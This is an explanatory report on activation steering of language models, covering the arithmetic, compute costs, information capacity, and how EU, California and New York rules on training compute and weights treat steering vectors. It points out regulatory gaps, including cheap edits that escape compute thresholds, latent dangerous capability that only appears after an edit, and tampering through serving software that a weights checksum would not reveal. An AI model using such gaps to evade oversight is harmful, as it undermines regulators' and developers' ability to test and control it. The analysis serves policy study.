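# Adding capabilities to AI models by editing activations, and whether training-based rules miss it

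## Activations, weights and the rules that count training

Activation editing, also called activation steering or activation engineering, changes what an AI model does while it is running. Someone alters some of the intermediate numbers in the model's calculation, then lets the calculation continue to its answer. The stored model does not change. Since about 2023, researchers have used the technique to make language models more or less flattering, to reduce toxic text, and more recently to raise scores in mathematics.

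Editing activations matters for policy because many of the rules that governments and AI companies have written for advanced AI apply at training, the long, expensive process that produces a model. These rules depend on how much computation went into a model or on who holds the resulting file. Editing activations while a model runs need not involve a new model or a new file. The rules may therefore have a gap if such edits can make a model much more capable. The gap is small if the edits mostly change a model's manner or bring out what a decent prompt would have brought out anyway.

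### One token's path through a model

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full mathematics.

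When a model processes the unfinished sentence "I hate you because", it starts by looking up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that is often used in this research, each row has 1,600 numbers. The row for the last token, "because", is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a vector the model updates as it processes the token.

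The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer does two calculations and adds both results back into the vector. The first, attention, brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "because" comes to carry something about "hate". The second, the feed-forward block, works on the one vector alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. With x for the vector:

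x_mid = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens' vectors)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

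The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. Layers affect one another only through this sum, so if an outsider adds a vector after layer 16, layer 17 receives it exactly as if layer 16 had added it. The addition persists unless a later layer cancels it.

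All the matrices in this account are weights. Training sets them, and they are stored in a file and stay the same for every input. The vectors are activations, which the model computes for each input and normally discards. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, compared with 1,600 numbers in the stream for each token at each layer. Saved activations record how the model handled one piece of text, but only a copy of the weights gives someone the model itself.

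### The simplest edit

The basic activation edit is a single addition:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers of the same length as h, and a is a number that sets the strength. The later layers use h' instead of h.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a simple method to compute v. They ran a model on the prompt "Love" and again on the prompt "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they scaled the difference and added it to the activations during a run on "I hate you because", the model produced a declaration of love instead of the insult it had produced before.

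A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because prompts like "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than one way. To reduce this noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question but ended in a different answer letter, one for the behaviour they wanted and one for its opposite. Steering vectors can also be made without matched pairs. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged a reasoning model's activations over passages where it abandons one approach and tries another, then subtracted the average over their whole dataset. Adding the resulting vector increased this backtracking, and subtracting it reduced it.

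A toy model with a three-number residual stream shows the arithmetic. Suppose two prompts that display some behaviour give the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 1). Two prompts that display the opposite give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives

v = (2, −1, 0)

The third number varied from prompt to prompt, but it varied equally in both sets, so it drops out, which is the purpose of averaging. Suppose a new input gives h = (0.5, 2, 1), and say the score for the token "yes" is the first number, the score for "no" is the second, and there are no other tokens. Without an edit the scores are 0.5 and 2, and softmax gives "yes" a probability of 18%. Without changing any weights, setting a = 1 makes the vector (2.5, 1, 1) and raises "yes" to 82%, and setting a = 2 makes it (4.5, 0, 1) and raises "yes"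 to 99%.

In a real model, somebody has to find the right layer and strength, mostly by trial. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and found that larger multipliers made the text worse. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 edited runs for each behaviour in each model. They also found a way to shorten the search, using a measure of how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along v to pick three promising layers. On multiple-choice questions, the best of the three recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable improvement. The size of that improvement varied a lot. Steering took one model from choosing the short-sighted reward 24% of the time to 98%, while the best edit for flattery in another moved the figure only from 86% to 88%.

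Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that many networks add at a given layer, and it is stored in the same file as the other weights. If an edit adds the same v at every token, an engineer could save a·v in that file as a bias and get identical output. This is a problem for anyone drafting a rule, because whether such an edit changes the weights may depend on where its 1,600 numbers are stored.

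### What someone has to supply

A fixed vector computed from forward passes (single runs of the model from input to output) is the kind of edit that takes the fewest resources. It requires some contrasting prompts and the ability to read and alter activations. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

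Alternatively, a developer can train the vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, started with a vector of zeros and froze all the model's weights. The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and a program checked the answers. The training procedure compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem and adjusted the vector to make better-than-average attempts more likely. Each adjustment used 128 problems, or about 2,000 attempts. The finished vector is still a short list of numbers to add at run time. But making it is training in the ordinary sense, though of very few numbers, because it requires backward passes, in which the software works back from the result to find how each trainable number should change.

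The strongest claims for activation edits rest on vectors of this sort. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* builds on *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), which reports that trained vectors alone matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks, but concludes that the training amplified skills already latent in the model. A capability is latent if the model has it but does not show it under ordinary prompting, and absent if it cannot be produced by any prompt or by any edit that draws only on what the model already holds. The difference also appears in image models. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors fell short of fine-tuning when a model had to learn to draw a subject it previously could not.

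The remaining option is to get activations by running a second model, the donor. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) ran the donor on its input up to a middle layer and took the vector for the last token. They paused the recipient at one of its middle layers, combined the two vectors by adding them, averaging them, or replacing the recipient's with the donor's, and then let the recipient continue. For models that represent things too differently, they propose a matrix that translates one model's activations into the other's, which a developer would learn once per pair of models from general text. In one test, the donor's prompt said that a certain person was at a certain landmark, and the recipient had to name the country. The recipient's prompt did not contain the answer, so it had to come from the donor's activations.

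This arrangement needs the donor running at all times, because each new input calls for new activations and no fixed set of numbers can be saved and reused. Whoever operates the recipient must therefore also operate the donor or have access to one that someone else operates. A good translation between the two models also does not guarantee a useful transfer. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a map between two small models that reached a similarity near 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but the recipient's answers did not improve.

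### Counting a training run

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human ratings or on problems with checkable solutions.

The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. In many common layers a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks the growth of AI. (A parameter is one weight.) The backward pass costs roughly twice as much again. That makes 6, and hence the standard estimate:

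training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, so this run would need about 47,000 A100s for a week. Making a steering vector takes roughly five minutes on one A100, which is about a hundred-millionth of the compute for the training run.

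### Why the rules settled on training

The rules depend on a training run, a compute threshold, possession of the weights, or some combination of these, and there were good reasons for choosing each criterion.

The capability arises during a large training run, which is easy to notice. Companies plan these runs carefully because they are expensive, so they know roughly what they will build before they start, and a government can require advance notice.

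Compute thresholds pick out the few training runs that deserve attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The argument for these thresholds relies on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute predict text better, which tends to go with being better at most other things. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, can be estimated beforehand, and can be verified by cloud providers without seeing a company's secrets. They also argue that because compute tracks cost, a threshold leaves small firms alone. The 10^26 threshold was selective for a while. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model above it and, based on the trend, expected around 30 by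 the start of 2027.

Training compute is a loose proxy for risk. It correlates loosely with predictive accuracy, as accuracy does with capability and capability with risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. Heim and Koessler wanted to use it only as an initial filter, followed by tests of the actual capabilities of the models it caught.

The weights file contains the full result of the training run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $70 million in computing alone, but copying the file costs almost nothing. For this reason, the US order asked companies to report how they protected their weights, and the AI Act sets cybersecurity duties for the largest models.

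Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is difficult to get around because a developer who trains with less compute ends up with a weaker model. Activation edits challenge this step in their case most, since it is quite persuasive as long as a model's capability is more or less settled when training ends. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommend leaving post-training out of the count, partly because it then used so little compute (usually about 1% of pre-training) and partly because downstream developers repeat it so often. They therefore already allowed for large gains that would not be counted, and proposed that evaluators apply such improvements themselves when they test a model.

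Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, identified a bigger weakness in training-based rules. Newer models do better when they spend more computation on each question. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation at run time could perform like one trained with 10^27. Ord argues that the thresholds target dangerous objects, when the danger may lie in how someone uses the object. Activation edits would be another example, and in one respect a worse one. Extra run-time computation is expensive for every question, which limits misuse somewhat, but adding a fixed vector to GPT-2-XL's stream takes only about 3,200 operations per token, on top of the 3 billion the model already needs.

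### The argument in four premises

The worry about activation edits then comes to this:

1. The rules attach to training runs, compute thresholds and possession of weights.
2. Activation edits can add capability to a model.
3. Such edits trigger none of those three.
4. The capability they add is large enough to matter.

If all four premises hold, a model can become significantly more dangerous without triggering any rule. Some of these premises are weaker than others. The first depends largely on what the rules say, and some rules may apply more broadly than a reader would expect from their headline numbers.

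The second depends on what "add" means. The premise is easy to satisfy if raising a model's score counts as adding capability. It is much harder to satisfy if the model has to gain a capability it lacked, and a vector distilled from the model's own activations looks like an unpromising way to do that. Latent capability can still be harmful. A model that gives real help with a cyberattack only after an edit is a problem for anyone who tested it without the edit, but this is a testing problem that better tests might fix.

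Evaluating the fourth premise requires comparing activation edits with prompting and fine-tuning. Someone who can edit a model's activations can usually also write it a better prompt, and often fine-tune it, so an edit matters for the rules only to the extent that it achieves more than those methods.

The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. A fixed vector computed from forward passes is the edit least likely to count as training, but it can draw only on what the model already knows. A trained vector can draw on new problems and new rewards, but making one requires a small training run. A live donor model can supply what the recipient clearly lacks, but the donor had to be trained too and may already be over the threshold.

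## What the legal texts count as training, modification and access

The first premise, that the rules depend on training runs, compute thresholds and possession of weights, is a claim about the wording of the laws. The simplest way to check it is to see how each law would treat one concrete activation edit.

### One steering vector in numbers

Take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 14 billion parameters, 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in its residual stream, and suppose its developer pre-trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Those are roughly the dimensions of Qwen3-14B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training run took

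6 × (14 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Somebody now makes a steering vector for this model from 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, half of them showing a behaviour and half its opposite. That needs only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × (14 × 10^9) × 500,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP

One A100 running at its rated speed would finish in about 45 seconds. Training the vector by reinforcement learning takes far more compute, though still little compared with the original training run. With 500 adjustments, 2,000 attempts per adjustment and 1,000 tokens per attempt, the model would process a billion tokens, using around 10^20 FLOP.

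With a separate vector for each of the 40 layers, the resulting file holds 204,800 numbers and takes up 0.4 MB at two bytes per number. The weights take up 28 GB, about 70,000 times as much. A vector for a single layer would fit in 10 KB.

### What the EU adds up

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to fall into this category when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Training the 14-billion-parameter model took about a third of that amount.

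*Recital 111*, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, explains what belongs in the total. It is part of the act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties itself. The recital counts the computation for any work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", and gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data as examples. This wording does not require the weights to change, so it covers extracting a steering vector before release to raise the model's scores. The words "prior to deployment" seem to exclude the same work done a month after release.

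Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company "forms part of the same model's lifecycle", whether before or after release. The Commission also expects companies below the compute threshold to keep tracking their compute throughout that lifecycle, in case the total exceeds the threshold. As a general rule, they should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

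The compute the developer uses to extract its own vector therefore counts toward the total, but it is too small to matter. Adding 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP to 3 × 10^24 raises the total by about one part in 200 million, while the Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%. The developer would have to extract about 500 million such vectors to reach 10^25.

Some of the Commission's exclusions matter more than the size of the vector. Companies need not count the compute used to train a parent model when they use it for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Developers can therefore already transfer capabilities from one model to another without counting the first model's training compute. Deriving a vector from a donor model's activations looks similar enough to distillation that the same exclusion would probably apply.

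A live donor is harder to classify, because the Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the donor and the model it runs alongside count as one model. When a developer creates a model by combining weights, for instance by averaging two models, the Commission wants the training compute of both included in the total. Suppose the 14-billion-parameter model runs alongside a donor that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each is under the threshold, but their combined training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. If a product always runs the two together, a regulator could treat them as one model and add their training compute. The company could reply that both sets of weights remain separate and intact, and that two models exchanging numbers are no more a single model than two models exchanging text.

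### When an outsider's edit creates a new provider

Most of the act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Someone else who changes the model, a downstream modifier, can become a provider too, but according to the European Commission only if the change leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

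Those words would cover an activation edit with a large enough effect. But the Commission's "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 10^24 FLOP, about 70 million times what the extracted vector took and 10,000 times what the trained one took. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model of this class is one third of 10^23 FLOP, which is still about two million times what the extracted vector took.

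The compute used to extract the vector may count as zero. The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a company adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For any model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, and extracting a vector from forward passes updates no parameters. Oddly, the answer might change under these definitions if the engineer then saved the same numbers in the weights file as a bias.

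The compute test fits activation edits badly. The Commission explains that it chose this test because modifications typically involve training on additional data, so compute is a fair measure of how much a model has changed. It expected few modifiers to meet the criterion at first and described it as forward-looking. It also, sensibly, wanted to spare the very large number of people who fine-tune models from paperwork. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* and similar work, a small amount of training produced a large change in scores, which makes the assumption that compute tracks change look weaker.

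The guidelines call the one-third compute threshold "indicative", so lawyers could disagree about whether a modifier who stays below it can still become a provider. A lawyer arguing for wider coverage would point out that the actual condition is a significant change, that compute is only evidence of it, and that the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. A lawyer for the modifier would cite the European Commission's own questions and answers, which say that modifiers become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the threshold. The second reading seems more likely to prevail in practice, since a modifier who relied on the Commission's published explanation would have a good complaint if the Commission changed its position. Neither document binds the Court of Justice, which has the final say.

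One of six outside studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes categorising modified models as new ones "based on behavioural changes". In another, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. They also warn that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell new models from modified ones.

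For models with systemic risk, the one-third rule moves duties to anyone who modifies a model heavily. The Commission justifies this on the ground that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification changes the risk, which suggests that the original provider should foresee the effect of lighter modifications. On that reading, a stranger who makes a steering vector has no duties under the act, but the original provider should have considered such edits when assessing the model.

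### Designation by capability

Besides the route based on training compute, Article 51(1) lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include training compute, number of parameters, benchmark results, level of autonomy, the tools a model can use, and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

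This power covers the simplest case, in which an activation edit makes a small model as capable as the best models in the world. The Commission could designate that model however little compute the edit took. Recital 111 anticipates that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

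Designation has fairly severe limits, though. Models are judged against the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those improve. A vector that made the 14-billion-parameter model usefully better at one dangerous task would still leave it far below that standard in general. Someone at the Commission or on the panel also has to learn of the edit, and the provider takes on the extra duties only when it receives the designation decision. Before that, nobody has to report a capability gain as such. Unless the Commission adopts further benchmarks, a company has to notify it only if a model meets the compute criteria.

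It is also unclear who would have to comply. Designation applies to a model and binds its provider. If a third party publishes a vector for an open-weight model, the act does not specify whether the designated model is the original, whose developer may never have seen the vector, or the combination, which may have no provider.

A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can keep it out of the class by persuading the Commission that it is not among the most advanced models. The company must then notify the Commission again when there is "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind that decision. An activation edit that greatly raised the model's scores would be such a change, however little compute it took.

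### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these provisions unchanged. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, still has 10^25 FLOP in Article 51.

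The same law introduced different wording about modification in its ban on selling AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

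Under the image ban, a small edit counts against the provider. Suppose adding one vector to an image model makes it produce banned material. If a court considers that edit technically insignificant, the provider should have guarded against it. Under the one-third rule, by contrast, smaller edits bring fewer obligations. The image ban is narrow, but it shows that EU legislators can regulate what a slightly altered system does without measuring compute.

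### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies.

The phrase "other material modifications" is probably broad enough to cover activation edits, but it only determines which compute a developer must add to the total. A steering vector contributes 10^16 operations to a total that has to reach 10^26. The 14-billion-parameter model's total therefore stays at less than one-thirtieth of the threshold, whether or not the vector counts as a material modification.

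Another phrase in SB 53 could more plausibly cover activation edits. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. A developer that released a frontier model with a powerful steering vector might therefore have to publish a new report, depending partly on its own criteria.

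None of this applies to outsiders, such as someone who downloads an open frontier model and edits its activations. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing power to train the model.

New York's legislators directly considered the transfer of abilities from an expensive model to a cheap one. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 used a 10^26 threshold with a minimum cost, but it also covered models that a developer makes by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation costs more than $5 million in compute. It would not have covered a steering vector or a live donor, since distillation in that bill meant training a smaller model on a larger one. A vector also costs far less than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to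 California's law.

### "By any means": the bill that Newsom vetoed

California had nearly adopted a much broader definition. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples included fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Activation edits clearly fit this definition.

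The bill extended the developer's responsibilities to "covered model derivatives", which included copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning. Before release, the developer had to consider whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its testing had to address the possibility that other people would modify the model. Responsibility passed to someone else only if that person fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The original developer remained responsible for all smaller modifications, including every steering vector.

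Opponents objected to this allocation. They argued that a company that releases open weights cannot supervise what strangers do with them, so holding it responsible for modifications made by any means would discourage open release. Supporters replied that the company is the only party with the money and knowledge to test a model before it becomes impossible to recall. Both points seem partly right. A broader definition of modification requires the original developer to predict more, and activation edits are cheap enough for many people to try.

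Even so, SB 1047 would not have applied to the 14-billion-parameter model. Its modification rules applied only to changes to a "covered model", whose training had to use 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An edit to a smaller model was outside the bill, whatever it achieved. Newsom's veto message objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

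The revoked US executive order of 2023 defined dual-use foundation models to include any that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance, so a regulator would not need to wait for anyone to make the edit. But the order's interim reporting rule was still based on compute.

### Rules about weights

Other duties concern access to a model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines include major breaches related to the model, such as the theft of its parameters, among the serious incidents that providers must report. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer.

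Whether a steering vector counts as a weight depends on the legal definition. California defines a weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A vector extracted by subtracting averages does not meet this definition because no one adjusted it through training. A vector made by reinforcement learning did go through training, but it is unclear whether a number stored beside the model is "in" it. The 2023 executive order had no training condition and counted as a weight any numerical parameter within a model that helped determine its outputs, so even an extracted vector would qualify once an engineer saved it as a bias.

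The distinction between editing weights and editing activations could matter after a break-in. SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident any unauthorised "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. An intruder who writes a bias into the weights file has modified the weights, but one who adds the same vector through the software that runs the model gets identical behaviour without changing the file. A prosecutor might still argue that the second intruder accessed the weights, and the law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk, whether or not weights were involved. The EU's wording is easier to apply, because tampering with the software that serves a model is, on any natural reading, a breach related to the model or its infrastructure.

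These rules protect nothing once a developer publishes the weights. The US export rule of January 2025 did not cover published weights either. It required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply. If the rule had survived, anyone could have sent the 14-billion-parameter model abroad, with or without a vector.

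### The same vector in different hands

The table shows how the EU and California rules apply to the 14-billion-parameter model and, for comparison, to a hypothetical open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Who adds the vector | 14-billion-parameter model | Model above both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | EU: covered as the same model, with light duties. California: outside. | EU: covered, with systemic-risk duties. California: covered; a new transparency report is arguable. |
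| Host | EU: outside by compute; arguable if the change is significant. California: outside. | EU: same answer, but with systemic-risk duties if the host becomes a provider. California: outside. |
| Private user | Outside both. | Outside both. |

The smaller model's original developer has few duties because the act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from most documentation requirements. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and a steering vector hardly affects either.

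Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may apply to models a company never releases. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If a bank steers its own model to assess loan applications, that model might count as being on the market.

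For a host (a company that runs the model on its own machines for others to use), the outcome depends on the unresolved argument about "indicative". The consequences are greater with the larger model, because a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk takes on the duties for that class, including evaluation and incident reporting. The Commission seems very unlikely to impose all this on a host for adding 0.4 MB of numbers, unless the effect was dramatic.

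Sometimes the customer supplies the vector and the host applies it. The Commission has considered a similar arrangement, in which a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's interface, and suggested that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. By that measure, the host, rather than the customer, made the edit.

A private user who downloads the model and steers it at home does not place anything on the market or train anything of the required size. Publishing the vector probably changes little. The file is hard to call a general-purpose model because it cannot perform any task by itself, and someone who gives it away as a hobby is not supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Ordinary criminal law still applies to whatever the user does with the model's answers.

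## Theory: what an activation edit can and cannot add

Several of these rules treat a steering vector differently depending on whether it counts as a change to the weights, though the model's output is often the same either way.

### One change, two packages

A feed-forward block ends by multiplying a vector z by a matrix W. If the model has a bias term there, it also adds a constant vector b, and the result goes into the residual stream:

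x_next = x_mid + W z + b

Adding a steering vector v with strength a at this point, for every token, gives

x_next + a·v = x_mid + W z + (b + a·v)

The right-hand side is exactly what an unedited model would compute if its bias were b + a·v. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to group steering with fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes W and b, while a steering vector changes only b. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources, changes only W, by adding the product of two thin matrices.

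Storing the bias requires a bias term, and many recent models, including the Llama family, have none at this point in the network. No change to an existing matrix W can add the same vector for every z, because W z is zero when z is zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) accordingly states that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is right if "weights" means the existing matrices. But an engineer can add a bias term with a few lines of code.

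An edit that depends on the input is not equivalent to adding a bias, but some edits of this kind can be made by changing weight matrices instead. Projection steering removes the component of an activation h along a unit vector d, giving h' = h − d(dᵀh). Because this operation is linear, replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − d dᵀW has the same effect.

Rescaled edits fit into neither. The UNLOCK method (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) carries a direction from one model to another. It shrinks the activation to length 1, adds the direction, and stretches the result back to the original length. With the direction (1, 0) at strength 1, the activation (3, 4) becomes about (4.5, 2.2), a change of (1.5, −1.8). The activation (4, 3) becomes about (4.7, 1.6), a change of (0.7, −1.4), so no single bias can produce both changes.

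The reverse, reproducing a given fine-tune with an activation edit, is harder. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a small change to a feed-forward block's input with that of a small change to its weights. To a first approximation, the two effects differ by a single term, which an edit placed after the block can supply. When they trained edits at the end of each layer, accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. However, their framework lets an edit depend on the current activation, which makes it more flexible than a fixed vector.

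Even then, fine-tuning and activation edits differ. Fine-tuning a feed-forward block changes only what the block adds to the residual stream. An edit after the block acts on the sum of that output and what was already in the stream, and cannot easily separate the two. Training the block and the edit together beat training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

For a fixed vector, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show what gets lost. They take a LoRA fine-tune, scale it by a strength s, and approximate its effect on a hidden layer:

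h'(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h'/∂s

The derivative is a vector that can be added to the stream, but it differs for each input x. Averaging it over a dataset gives a single fixed vector. The approximation error grows with the square of s, and the averaging discards whatever the fine-tune does differently for different inputs. A fixed vector can therefore copy a fine-tune well if the fine-tune has roughly the same effect on every input, such as making answers longer or more formal, but it will do so badly if the fine-tune taught the model many separate facts.

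When the edit is a constant or a projection, editing at inference and changing the weights are two ways to make the same change, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently needs a reason other than what the model does. Two possible reasons are that a host can switch a vector on for one customer and off for the next, and that a checksum of the weights file would reveal a new bias but not a vector that the software adds later.

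### How much fits in a vector

The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers in its residual stream. At 16 bits each, a steering vector for one layer holds

5,120 × 16 = 81,920 bits

This limit holds however the vector is made. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, convert such limits into token counts by dividing by the information in one token, which is at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token holds at most about 17 bits, and the vector could encode at most 4,800 tokens, or around ten pages.

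They also measured how much of this room a model can use. They froze the model and trained a single vector, placed in front of the text, until the model could reproduce a given passage from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book with 99% accuracy. With random words the maximum fell to 792 tokens, because the model could no longer predict part of the text. By their measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits for a book passage, out of 65,536 bits of storage. These vectors entered at the input as an extra token, which every layer can attend to. A steering vector shares the residual stream with the information already there, so it probably has less usable room.

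Models can store far more than a steering vector can. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds that they store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. Even at 2 bits, the 14-billion-parameter model can store 28 billion bits, about 340,000 times as much as one steering vector. With a separate vector at each of the model's 40 layers, the ratio is still about 8,500. And 16 bits per number is a high estimate of the vector's capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per trained parameter for an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, the vector's 5,120 numbers would hold about 10,000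 bits.

A steering vector therefore cannot teach a model organic chemistry. But selecting a capability takes far fewer bits than storing it. If a model can already do a million different things, 20 bits are enough to pick one.

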